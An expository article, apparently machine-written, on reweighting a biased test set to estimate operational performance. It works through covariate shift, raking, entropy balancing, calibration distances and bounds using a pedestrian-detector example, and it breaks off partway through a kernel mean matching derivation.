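# Reweighting a biased test set to estimate performance in operation

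## How weights turn a test score into an operational estimate

Reweighting a test set is a statistical method for estimating how well a system will perform in operation when the mix of cases there differs from the mix in the test set. A test set is a collection of labelled cases, each with the right answer recorded. The usual score is a plain average over these cases, such as the share of images that a classifier gets wrong. If 20% of the test images show night scenes but 40% of driving happens at night, errors at night count for half as much as they should. Reweighting leaves the system unchanged and gives each test case a weight, a non-negative number that sets how much the case counts in the average, so that the weighted test set resembles operation.

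The method's main advantage is that it needs no correct answers for the cases seen in operation. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes the typical case in medicine. A healthcare system wants to use a risk model on all its patients. Its databases hold the patients' characteristics, but the outcomes are missing (establishing them may take a specialised assessment) or too few to score the model against. Enough outcomes exist only for another group, such as trial participants.

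### Where the mismatch comes from

Most test sets reflect how somebody was able to get the data. Huang, Smola and colleagues give the example of breast-cancer screening in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*. Most women who attend are middle-aged and have probably attended within the last three years, so the sample does not match the population's ages and has very few diseased cases. Cleaning the data can also bias a test set. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues), Amos Storkey points out that people who compile handwriting samples may throw away illegible characters, which removes some characters more often than others.

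Other mismatches are deliberate. Survey designers oversample groups they expect to have a large effect on the result, and developers discard common cases to balance them against rare ones. A tester studying how a detector fails in rain at night will collect more images of those conditions than ordinary driving would supply. This helps find faults, but the unweighted average score can't be used to predict performance in operation.

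*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) lists time, alongside collection procedures, as a reason why evaluation data differ from deployment data. One of Storkey's examples is network-intrusion software that a company developed on data from four years ago.

To correct the test set's bias, the tester needs information about operation. The most informative source is an operational sample, which consists of cases recorded in use, usually without correct labels. Sometimes the tester has only operational totals, such as a fleet operator's figure that 40% of driving happens at night, or a histogram of vehicle speeds. Either a sample or totals can be enough to compute weights.

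### A worked example: the pedestrian detector

An engineer tests a pedestrian detector on 1,000 images that each show a pedestrian, and counts the images where it misses the person. Most of the images come from dry days, but vehicle records show a different mix of weather in operation.

| Condition | Test images | Misses | Miss rate | Share of operation | Weight | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
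| Day, dry | 700 | 14 | 2% | 45% | 0.64 | 9 |
| Day, rain | 100 | 6 | 6% | 15% | 1.5 | 9 |
| Night, dry | 150 | 12 | 8% | 25% | 1.67 | 20 |
| Night, rain | 50 | 10 | 20% | 15% | 3 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% | 100% | average 1 | 68 |

The raw miss rate is 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%. To estimate the rate in operation, the engineer can weight the four miss rates by their operational shares and add them: 0.45 × 2% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.15 × 20% = 6.8%.

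Weighting each image gives the same figure. An image's weight is its condition's share of operation divided by that condition's share of the test set: 0.45/0.70 ≈ 0.64 for a dry day, 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 for a rainy day, 0.25/0.15 ≈ 1.67 for a dry night and 0.15/0.05 = 3 for a rainy night. An image from a rainy night therefore counts as three images, and one from a dry day as about two thirds of an image. Before rounding, the weights add up to 1,000, the number of images in the test set. The weighted misses add up to 68, so the estimated miss rate in operation is 6.8%.

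The gap of 2.6 percentage points exists only because the miss rate varies with the conditions and the mix of conditions differs between test and operation. If the detector missed 4.2% of pedestrians in every condition, no choice of weights would change the score. Steingrimsson and colleagues use the term "prediction error modifier" for a variable that a model's error varies with, and light and rain are both modifiers here. In their illustration, which has a single input variable, the model's squared error and the weight both rise with that variable, so the unweighted score is too optimistic. A test set full of deliberately hard cases usually has the opposite effect, making a system look worse than it is in use.

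### The identity behind the weights

The labelled test cases come from the test distribution $P$, and the cases in use come from the operational distribution $Q$. Their probabilities (or densities, for continuous quantities) are $p$ and $q$. Each case has an input $x$, such as an image, and an outcome $y$, such as the true position of the pedestrian. The loss $\ell(x,y)$ is the penalty for the system's answer on that case. For a miss rate, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The system is fixed, so its answer depends only on $x$.

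The wanted quantity is the expected loss under $Q$, the average loss over all cases in operation:

$$E_Q[\ell(X,Y)] = \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Now multiply and divide each term by $p(x,y)$:

$$E_Q[\ell(X,Y)] = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y) = E_P\!\left[\frac{q(X,Y)}{p(X,Y)}\,\ell(X,Y)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, for which there are labels. (With continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.) The division is valid only where $p(x,y)$ is above zero, so the support of $P$, the set of cases it can produce, has to cover the support of $Q$.

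This is not yet usable, because the ratio involves the outcomes in operation and nobody has recorded those. Splitting each joint probability into two factors helps: $q(x,y) = q(x)\,q(y\mid x)$ and $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Suppose that the mix of inputs changes while the distribution of outcomes given the input stays the same. This situation is covariate shift. Then $q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)$, the two factors cancel, and

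$$E_Q[\ell(X,Y)] = E_P[w(X)\,\ell(X,Y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The function $w$ is the density ratio, which measures how much more common an input is in operation than in the test distribution. It depends only on inputs, so an unlabelled operational sample can be enough to estimate it. Some assumption linking the two distributions is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues call the problem unsolvable for two arbitrary distributions, since the outcomes in one could be anything, whatever the outcomes in the other.

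Storkey's example of covariate shift is the risk of lung cancer given a person's smoking habits. A ban on smoking in public changes how many people smoke heavily, but it does not change the risk for a person with given habits. He contrasts this with prior probability shift, now more often called label shift, in which the mix of true classes changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The standard example is spam filtering, where the proportion of spam rises but spam looks the same as before. Under label shift, the right weight depends on a case's class instead of its input. The screening sample that Huang and colleagues describe fits covariate shift badly. It has the wrong mix of ages, which weighting by age could correct, but it also has too few diseased women at a given age because recent screening has already found many of the cancers.

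In the pedestrian example the weights depend on light and rain, and the rest of the image plays no part. Light and rain are the matching features, the properties on which the weighted test set has to agree with operation. Writing $g$ for their values, the argument becomes

$$E_Q[\ell] = \sum_g q(g)\,E_Q[\ell\mid g] = \sum_g q(g)\,E_P[\ell\mid g] = \sum_g p(g)\,\frac{q(g)}{p(g)}\,E_P[\ell\mid g].$$

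The middle step uses the test miss rate within each condition in place of the operational one. This is usually harder to justify than assuming covariate shift on the whole image. Suppose that pedestrians on dry nights stand further from the car in operation than in the test images. The right answer for any given image is unchanged, but the operational miss rate for dry nights is no longer 8%, and weights on light and rain cannot correct for the difference.

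### Two ways to take the weighted average

With $n$ test cases, weights $w_i$ and losses $\ell_i$, the direct estimate is the weighted average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i.$$

If the weights are the true density ratios, each term has the operational loss as its expected value, so the estimate is unbiased. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

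In the pedestrian example the weights sum to 1,000 and the two forms agree. They differ when the weights are correct only up to an unknown constant factor, which is common. Suppose the engineer pools the 1,000 test images with 4,000 operational images and computes, for each condition, the odds that an image comes from operation. For rainy nights the odds are 600 to 50, or 12; for dry days they are 1,800 to 700, or about 2.57. Both are four times the correct weight, because the operational sample is four times as large as the test set. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels this factor. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) applies such odds weights, normalised by their sum, to labelled and unlabelled data with different inputs, then adds a correction from predicted outcomes to make the estimate more precise.

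Owen (2018) explains why the self-normalised form converges in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on simulation. As the number of cases grows, the average of $w_i\ell_i$ tends to the value being estimated and the average weight tends to 1, so their quotient tends to the value being estimated. For a finite test set the quotient has a small bias, which is normally acceptable. A self-normalised miss rate always lies between 0% and 100%, whereas the direct estimate can exceed 100% when the test set happens to contain too many heavily weighted cases.

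The direct form is still correct when a condition is missing from the test set, provided the loss there is zero, but Owen notes that the self-normalised form is not. Suppose that 10% of operation takes place in snow, that the test set has no snow, and that the detector never misses anyone in snow. The other four conditions keep their proportions within the remaining 90%. The true miss rate is 0.9 × 6.8%, or about 6.1%. The direct form gives that figure, while the self-normalised form gives 6.8% because it averages over only the other four conditions. In practice, both forms need the test distribution to cover all of operation, because nobody could know that the detector is perfect in snow without testing it there.

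### Four premises

The case for trusting a weighted score comes down to four premises:

1. Outcomes given the matching features are the same in the test distribution and in operation.
2. The support of the test distribution covers that of the operational distribution.
3. The operational sample or totals are themselves representative of operation.
4. There are enough test cases, above all where the weights are large, for a stable estimate.

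Steingrimsson and colleagues state versions of the requirements on outcomes, coverage and representative data as formal conditions for estimating a model's error in a new population. The system under test does not have to be accurate, or even a reasonable model of its task, because the identity holds whatever the losses are.

"The same outcomes" has to mean the same distribution of outcomes, since Steingrimsson and colleagues show that equal averages are not enough. For example, patients of a given age and body weight may have the same average blood pressure in two hospitals, but with more variation in one of them. A model that predicts blood pressure will have a larger squared error there, and reweighting the test set by age and body weight will not correct for the difference. An unlabelled operational sample cannot reveal this failure because it contains no outcomes. Evaluators therefore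 have to justify the premise from domain knowledge or collect at least a few labels in operation.

Coverage is easier to check because the operational inputs are available. If vehicles record snow and the test set has none, an evaluator can see the gap before computing any weights.

The operational data must reflect the conditions in which the vehicles actually drive, and this requirement often gets too little attention. Suppose that the vehicles upload few recordings in bad weather, so the engineer believes that the shares are 50% dry day, 15% rainy day, 30% dry night and 5% rainy night. The weighted miss rate is then 5.3% instead of 6.8%, because the weights match the test set to the mix of uploaded recordings rather than to the mix of driving conditions.

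Finally, the estimate is less certain when a heavily weighted group has few cases. Rainy nights account for only 50 of the 1,000 images but 3.0 percentage points of the 6.8% weighted rate. One more miss there adds 0.3 points to the weighted rate, against about 0.06 points for one more miss on a dry day. The ten misses in those 50 images could easily have been seven or thirteen by chance, which would have made the weighted rate 5.9% or 7.7%. Even with perfect weights, weighted test averages of the features can differ from their operational averages, and Huang and colleagues derive a bound on this gap. One term in the bound is $B^2/m$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the weights and $m$ is the number of labelled cases. If $B$ triples, keeping that term the same requires nine times as many labelled cases.

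### Origins in survey sampling

Survey statisticians met the problem first, in surveys where some units are more likely to enter the sample than others. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson published an estimator that weights each unit by the inverse of its probability of inclusion. A unit with value $Y_i$ enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and then contributes $Y_i/\pi_i$, so its expected contribution is $\pi_i \times Y_i/\pi_i = Y_i$, whatever the value of $\pi_i$. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) note in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that this showed unbiased estimation is possible with unequal probabilities, provided that they are known and none of them is zero.

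If a test set is drawn from operation by keeping each case with features $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, then $p(x)$ is proportional to $\pi(x)\,q(x)$, so the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is proportional to $1/\pi(x)$. The requirement that $\pi(x)$ be non-zero is the coverage premise in another form. Testers usually lack the survey designer's knowledge of $\pi$. Their test sets are closer to what de Waal and Scholtus call nonprobability samples, such as opt-in online surveys, whose selection probabilities are generally unknown. Testers then have to derive the weights by comparing the test set with operation.

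The term covariate shift comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which concerns fitting a model rather than testing one. Shimodaira showed that, in large samples, the density ratio is the best weight for fitting when the model has the wrong form, and equal weights are best when the form is right. Testing still requires the density ratio when the form is right, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. The model can therefore have larger errors in some conditions, and its average error then depends on how often each condition occurs.

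### Why weights call for optimisation

The engineer with four conditions could find the weights by counting and dividing, but this soon stops working as features are added. Twenty yes-or-no features make 2^20 combinations, just over a million, and 1,000 images can fill at most 1,000 of them. A continuous feature such as brightness is even worse, because hardly any two images share a value, so almost every cell contains one image or none.

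One way to get the weights is to estimate the densities $p$ and $q$ as smooth functions and divide $q$ by $p$. Huang and colleagues give two reasons against this. Where $p$ is small, a small error in its estimate can produce a huge weight. Estimating two whole distributions may also be more work than necessary, since the problem requires only one number per test case. Chen and colleagues add that separate density estimates can be poor when the inputs have many dimensions, as images and text do.

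Counting also fails when the engineer has only totals for operation. Suppose the engineer knows that 40% of driving happens at night and 30% in rain, but not how often the two coincide. Rainy nights could make up anything from 0% to 30% of operation. Each value in that range gives a set of weights that matches both totals exactly, and the weighted miss rate varies from 5.6% to 8.0% across these sets. The engineer therefore needs another criterion to choose among them.

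The way out is to treat the weights themselves as the unknowns and solve for them. A common template is

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_n}\; D\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\varphi(x_i),\; m_Q\right) + \lambda\,R(w) \quad \text{subject to } w_i \ge 0,\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

Here $\varphi(x_i)$ lists the matching features of test case $i$, and $m_Q$ contains the averages of those features in operation. $D$ measures the remaining mismatch, and $R$ penalises uneven weights, which reduce the effective sample size (roughly, the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate). $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With one yes-or-no feature for each of the engineer's four conditions and an exact match required, the solution is the earlier weights of 0.64, 1.5, 1.67 and 3. With only the two totals for night and rain, many sets of weights match exactly,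 and the choice of $R$ determines which miss rate between 5.6% and 8.0% the engineer will report.

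## Weights that match known totals

The engineer knows two totals: 40% of driving is at night and 30% is in rain. With the rule that weights average 1, these give only three equations for four weights. Survey statisticians often have too few equations for the same reason. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, give the example of age-group counts from one file and professional-group counts from another, with no table that crosses the two. From all the weights that reproduce the totals, they choose those closest to the starting weights. A test set normally starts with equal weights, so this method keeps the weights as close to equal as the totals allow.

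Most methods measure closeness by either Kullback–Leibler divergence or squared distance.

### Raking the pedestrian test set

Raking, or iterative proportional fitting, is the oldest of these methods and needs only multiplication. Deming and Stephan proposed it in *On a Least Squares Adjustment of a Sampled Frequency Table* (1940). Raking adjusts the weights to match one known total at a time, and repeats the cycle until they match all the totals.

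The engineer's test set is 80% day and 20% night, but operation is 60% day and 40% night. The first step multiplies the weight of every day image by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and that of every night image by 0.40/0.20 = 2. Light now matches, but rainy images make up only 17.5% of the total weight, compared with 30% in operation. The second step therefore multiplies the weights of rainy images by 0.30/0.175 ≈ 1.71 and those of dry images by 0.70/0.825 ≈ 0.85. This corrects the weather but raises the night share to 42.6%. The engineer repeats the two steps, and the remaining mismatch shrinks each time.

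| Stage | Day, dry | Day, rain | Night, dry | Night, rain | All night | All rain | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 70.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Light matched | 52.5% | 7.5% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 17.5% | 5.9% |
| Weather matched | 44.5% | 12.9% | 25.5% | 17.1% | 42.6% | 30.0% | 7.1% |
| Convergence | 46.3% | 13.7% | 23.7% | 16.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 6.9% |

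The final weights are 0.66 for a dry day, 1.37 for a rainy day, 1.58 for a dry night and 3.26 for a rainy night. They give a miss rate of 6.9%, close to the 6.8% the engineer would get from the full mix of conditions. Fienberg proves geometrically, in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* (1970), that the procedure converges for two-way tables.

Raking still works when there are too many cells, or combinations of feature values, to weight each one by counting and dividing. With twenty yes-or-no features, it needs twenty totals instead of counts for about a million cells. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for reweighting biased samples, compares raking to a regularised model because raking ignores the joint distribution and so avoids overfitting small cells.

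### Why the weights are exponential

Raking changes weights only by multiplication, and it treats all night images alike and all rainy images alike. Each final weight is therefore a baseline multiplied by a factor for each feature present. A dry-day image has weight 0.66, darkness multiplies this by 2.39, and rain multiplies it by 2.07. Equivalently, the logarithm of a weight is a constant plus a term for each feature. A short derivation shows that the solution also has this form when Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness.

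Let $\varphi(x_i)$ be the list of matching features for case $i$. In the example it has two entries, one equal to 1 at night and the other equal to 1 in rain, and both are otherwise 0. The operational totals are $m_Q = (0.4,\,0.3)$. For weights that average 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weighted test set from the unweighted one is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\log w_i$. It is zero when every weight equals 1 and positive otherwise. The problem is

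$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\log w_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\varphi(x_i) = m_Q.$$

Lagrange's method adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number (its multiplier). With $\alpha$ for the average weight and a vector $\theta$ for the totals, the Lagrangian is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\log w_i \;-\; \alpha\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i - 1\Big) \;-\; \theta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\varphi(x_i) - m_Q\Big).$$

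Setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero gives $\log w_i + 1 - \alpha - \theta^\top\varphi(x_i) = 0$, so $w_i$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\varphi(x_i))$. The requirement that the weights average 1 fixes the constant:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\varphi(x_i))}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \exp(\theta^\top\varphi(x_j))}.$$

An exponential is always positive, so the constraint $w_i \ge 0$ takes care of itself.

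It remains to find $\theta$. Substituting these weights back into the Lagrangian gives the dual problem, in which the multipliers are the only unknowns:

$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \exp(\theta^\top\varphi(x_i))\Big) - \theta^\top m_Q.$$

The gradient of $J$ is the weighted average of the features minus $m_Q$, so it is zero exactly when the weighted test set matches the known totals. The matrix of second derivatives is the weighted covariance of the features. A covariance matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, so $J$ is convex and any minimum is global. If none of the features is redundant, the minimum is also unique. Zhao and Percival recommend finding it with Newton's method in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust* (2015).

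The dual problem has one unknown per total, however large the test set is, so the engineer solves for 2 numbers instead of 1,000 weights. These are 0.87 for night and 0.73 for rain, the logarithms of 2.39 and 2.07. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) use the same exponential weights in *Entropic Projection Alignment* to estimate a model's performance on unlabelled data. The method requires a set of positive weights that meets the totals, which may not exist if the test set has no examples of a condition.

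Raking is a way of solving this dual. The University of Maryland lecture slides *Iterative Proportional Fitting and Survey Raking* explain that each pass minimises one convex function over the multipliers of a single feature, with the others held fixed. According to *Contingency tables with prescribed marginals*, Deming and Stephan instead set out to minimise a chi-square expression, a form of squared distance, and Ireland and Kullback took up the Kullback–Leibler criterion in 1968.

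### Entropy balancing

Classical raking handles categories, but operational totals may also include numerical summaries, such as an average speed of 52 km/h or the mean and variance of image brightness. The derivation above does not require yes-or-no features, so the same weighting method works for these totals when $\varphi$ includes speed, or brightness and its square.

Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, developed this version for studies that compare treated and untreated people. The untreated group usually has a different make-up, so entropy balancing reweights it until the chosen averages, variances and interactions exactly match those of the treated group. In testing, the labelled test set replaces the untreated group, and the operational sample or totals replace the treated group. Hainmueller acknowledges that the method borrows heavily from survey research,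 and *FRESH* (2026) identifies it with the raking case of survey calibration.

Hainmueller criticized the usual alternative, in which researchers fit a model of who gets treated, compute weights from it, find that the groups still differ, and adjust the model until they are satisfied. Entropy balancing constrains the weights so that the groups match on a list of features. Those features need no checking afterwards, but others still do. For example, a test set that matches operation on average speed may have far too few cars at 100 km/h.

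### Squared distance and calibration

Deville and Särndal left the choice of closeness measure open, in the 1990 report and in a better-known 1992 paper. They call the general method calibration because the weights must exactly reproduce the known totals of the features. For each measure, Lagrange's method gives the weight as a fixed function of a linear score of the features. This function is exponential for Kullback–Leibler divergence and linear for squared distance, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i-1)^2$.

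For the engineer's two totals, using squared distance gives a dry-day image a weight of 0.625. Night adds 1.125 and rain adds 1, so a rainy-night image has a weight of 2.75, compared with 3.26 under raking. Rainy nights make up 13.75% of the total weight, and the estimated miss rate is 6.7% instead of 6.9%.

Squared distance makes the weights a linear function of the image's characteristics, so they can be negative. Suppose the fleet works through a wet northern winter, with 70% of its driving at night and 70% in rain. Squared distance now gives dry-day images a weight of −0.11, so each pedestrian missed on a dry day would *lower* the estimated miss rate. Requiring non-negative weights sets the weight of dry days to zero, and 700 of the 1,000 images then have no effect on the estimate. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) describes this solution as a linear function cut off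 at zero. Raking keeps dry days at 0.18 but gives rainy nights a weight of 10.6, compared with 6.4 for unrestricted squared distance. Deville and Särndal mention that squared distance can produce negative weights and that raking occasionally produces extremely large ones, and they offer versions with a lower and an upper limit on each weight.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, all their distances lead to estimators with the same large-sample variance, and conclude that the choice between them may well depend on ease of computation. A tester cannot rely on this result, because it assumes a probability sample whose starting weights are already right on average. Matching the totals then corrects only chance errors, which shrink as the sample grows. The distances agree because an exponential is nearly a straight line for small corrections. The share of night driving in the engineer's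 test set is half that in operation, and collecting a million images in the same way would not change that or close the gap between 6.7% and 6.9%.

### Tolerances instead of exact equality

Matching the totals exactly can do more harm than good. Each extra total makes the weights more unequal, and the totals may themselves be estimates. If the fleet's figure of 40% comes from a few weeks of records, there is little point in matching it to the last decimal.

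José Zubizarreta's stable balancing weights (2015) allow each feature a tolerance. In the form given by *Using optweight to Estimate Stable Balancing Weights*, a software guide, the problem is

$$\min_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w_i-1)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\varphi_k(x_i) - m_{Q,k}\Big| \le \delta_k \;\text{ for each } k,\qquad w_i\ge \varepsilon,$$

together with the usual average of 1. Here $\delta_k$ is the tolerance for feature $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest weight allowed. Squared distance has a practical attraction in this setting. The usual formula for effective sample size is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, and for weights that average 1, making the squared distance small is the same as making this number large.

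Suppose the engineer accepts an error of two percentage points in each total. The optimal weights then give 38% night and 28% rain, the allowed totals closest to the original test set. The effective sample size rises from about 727 to 772, but the estimated miss rate drops from 6.7% to 6.4% because the weighted test set now has too much easy driving. The gain in precision is modest, and the added error is systematic, always in the same direction as the raw score's bias. Two points is a generous tolerance here, and half a point would reduce both the added error and the gain in precision.

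Tolerances also work with entropy balancing. *method_ebal*, the manual page for one implementation, describes the same trade of a little bias for better precision and notes that the problem becomes L1-regularised. This adds the penalty $\sum_k \delta_k|\theta_k|$ to the dual, which can set some multipliers to exactly zero, so a feature already close enough to its total has no effect on the weights.

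### The range that the totals allow

All the estimates so far agree with the two totals. To see how much the choice of distance has contributed, let $s$ be the share of rainy nights in operation. The totals then fix the other three shares: 0.4 − $s$ for dry nights, 0.3 − $s$ for rainy days and 0.3 + $s$ for dry days. Multiplying by the four miss rates and adding gives

$$\text{miss rate} = 5.6\% + 0.08\,s.$$

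Since $s$ can be anything from 0 to 0.3, this gives the range of 5.6% to 8.0% found earlier.

| Rule for choosing | Share of rainy nights | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 0% | 5.6% |
| Night and rain independent | 12% | 6.6% |
| Squared distance | 13.75% | 6.7% |
| Raking or entropy balancing | 16.3% | 6.9% |
| Largest possible | 30% | 8.0% |

With more features, a computer can find the ends of the range by linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the shares $\pi_g$ of the conditions, and $r_g$ is the miss rate in condition $g$. One program minimises $\sum_g \pi_g r_g$ and another maximises it, both under the constraints that the shares are non-negative, add up to 1 and meet the totals. The unknowns should be shares of conditions rather than separate weights on images, because separate weights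 could put all the weight on the 42 missed images, which include some from each condition, and so meet both totals with a miss rate of 100%.

*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) applies this pair of programs to opinion polls. Pollsters often estimate opinion in a region by predicting it for each demographic group and then weighting the groups by their size. This requires population counts for every combination of demographic features, but the census may publish only parts of that table. Marbach proves that the range is sharp, meaning that it contains exactly the values consistent with the published tables. A raked estimate that matches those tables therefore always falls inside the range.

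The programs can also use partial knowledge. If the engineer is confident that rainy nights make up between 10% and 20% of driving, adding those limits narrows the range to 6.4%–7.2%. Marbach warns against taking the midpoint as a default estimate, since nothing makes the middle of the range more likely than the rest. In the pedestrian example, the midpoint of 6.8% is correct only because rainy nights happen to make up half of their largest possible share.

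The width of the range depends on whether the features interact. The factor 0.08 in the formula is 20% − 8% − 6% + 2%, the amount by which the combined effect of darkness and rain exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Marbach found the same dependence in estimates for four Swiss referendums across 26 cantons. The ranges were modest compared with the differences between cantons, partly because the prediction model added up the effects of party and the census variables. When Marbach let those effects interact, the ranges became much wider.

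Estimates for one part of operation can be far less certain than the overall estimate. For night driving, the same totals are consistent with a miss rate anywhere from 8% to 17%, because anywhere from none to three quarters of night driving could be in rain. *balance* advises against using raked weights for subgroups if a method based on the joint distribution is available.

These ranges also treat the four measured miss rates as exact. At the upper end, each rainy-night image has a weight of 6, so one more miss among those 50 images would add 0.6 points. Marbach therefore calculates the range once for each plausible set of group predictions and reports a wider interval that covers both kinds of uncertainty.

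### When raking's choice is justified

Raking reliably gives the right answer in two situations. The first is when the loss has no interactions between the matching features. If the detector missed 12% of pedestrians on rainy nights, darkness would add 6 percentage points to the miss rate and rain would add 4, whether or not they coincided. The factor multiplying $s$ would then be zero, and every set of weights that meets the totals would give 5.6%, whatever the distance. In general, if the average loss given the features is $a + b^\top\varphi$, its weighted average is $a + b^\top m_Q$ for all such weights. A tester can look for interactions in the labelled test data, but 50 rainy-night images are enough to detect only large ones.

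The other situation concerns the mix of conditions. As *Bayes-raking* (2019) explains, raking preserves the cross-product ratios of the original table. For the test images, this ratio is (700 × 50)/(100 × 150) ≈ 2.33, so the odds of rain are 2.33 times as high at night as by day. Raking multiplies all night images by one factor and all rainy images by another, which leaves the ratio unchanged. It therefore finds the true shares if and only if the ratio is the same in operation. In the engineer's fleet, the ratio is (0.45 × 0.15)/(0.15 × 0.25) = 1.8. Because the test set overstates the association between night and rain, raking puts rainy nights at 16.3% instead of the true 15%.

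It is also enough for the density ratio on the matching features to have the exponential form derived above. It would have this form if the test drivers went out less often at night and less often in rain, and the two reductions multiplied, but not if they cancelled only drives that were both dark and wet. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) notes that weights from a logistic regression on the same features are equivalent to raking weights in large samples, so switching to logistic regression does not avoid the assumption. Zhao and Percival call entropy balancing doubly robust because either the condition on the loss or the one on the density ratio is enough.

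In an opinion poll, it can be reasonable to assume that age and education are related in the sample much as they are in the population. There is less reason to assume this kind of match for a test set, because the people who build it often choose combinations on purpose. Suppose that a tester adds 150 more rainy-night images and that the detector again misses 20% of the pedestrians. The detector and its operation are unchanged, so the totals are still 40% and 30%. But the cross-product ratio of the test set is now 9.33, and raking gives estimates of 22.6% for the share of rainy nights and 7.4% for the miss rate.

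A tester who has a record of the oversampling can undo it by giving the rainy-night images a starting weight of 1/4. Raking then finds the weights closest to those starting weights and again gives 6.9%. Without such a record, the tester could take the association from another source, such as weather and traffic data for another region. Marbach points out that pollsters do something similar when they apply a national pattern to every district, and that this assumes the pattern is the same everywhere. Adding one more total is a better remedy if the vehicles can supply it. Once the engineer learns that rainy nights make up 15% of driving, only one set of condition weights matches the totals, and both distances give 6.8%.

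## Kernel mean matching

With an operational sample, the engineer no longer depends on published totals. The engineer can compute the average of any feature over the 4,000 operational images, such as the square of the brightness, the number of street lamps, or whether it is raining at night. However, 1,000 weights cannot match every average exactly, and nobody knows in advance which features the miss rate depends on. In kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2006, the engineer supplies a measure of how similar two images are instead of an explicit list of features.

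### Kernels and kernel means

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of two lists of features, $k(x,x') = \langle\Phi(x),\Phi(x')\rangle$. (An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.) The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,x') = \exp(-\sigma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2),$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $x$ is brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 10$, images with brightness 0.2 and 0.3 have a similarity of 0.90, while images with 0.2 and 0.8 have a similarity of 0.03.

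The feature list behind this kernel is infinite. For a single number $x$, expanding the exponential gives entries proportional to $e^{-\sigma x^2}$, $e^{-\sigma x^2}x$, $e^{-\sigma x^2}x^2$ and so on for every higher power of $x$. The calculations below don't require storing the list, because they use only similarities, which the formula gives directly.

The kernel mean of a dataset is the average of its feature lists $\Phi(x)$. If two datasets have the same kernel mean, every entry of the list has the same average in both, and so does every weighted sum of entries, $g(x) = \langle h,\Phi(x)\rangle$. How similar the two datasets must be depends on the kernel. For a linear kernel, $k(x,x') = \varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x')$, the list contains just the matching features $\varphi(x)$, so the kernel mean contains only their averages, which very different distributions can share.

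Matching kernel means is a much stricter condition when the kernel is universal. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) adopts an earlier definition, under which a kernel is universal if it is continuous and weighted sums of its features can approximate any continuous function on a bounded input space arbitrarily closely. The Gaussian kernel is one example. If $P$ and $Q$ have the same kernel mean under a universal kernel, every weighted sum of features has the same average under both distributions. The same is then true of every continuous function, so $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Huang and colleagues stated this result in 2006, but Cortes and colleagues considered the original proof incomplete and supplied a full one.

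With unlimited data, the density ratio is the only weight function that makes the two kernel means equal, provided that the test distribution covers the inputs that occur in operation. An accurate score doesn't require recovering this ratio, because only the average loss has to be correct. Amoukou and colleagues therefore argue for matching selected averages without trying to recover the whole density ratio.

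### The quadratic program

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the test inputs and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ the operational sample. The squared distance between the weighted kernel mean of the test set and the kernel mean of the operational sample is

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \Phi(z_j)\Big\rVert^2.$$

Multiplying out the square leaves only inner products, and each of those is a value of the kernel:

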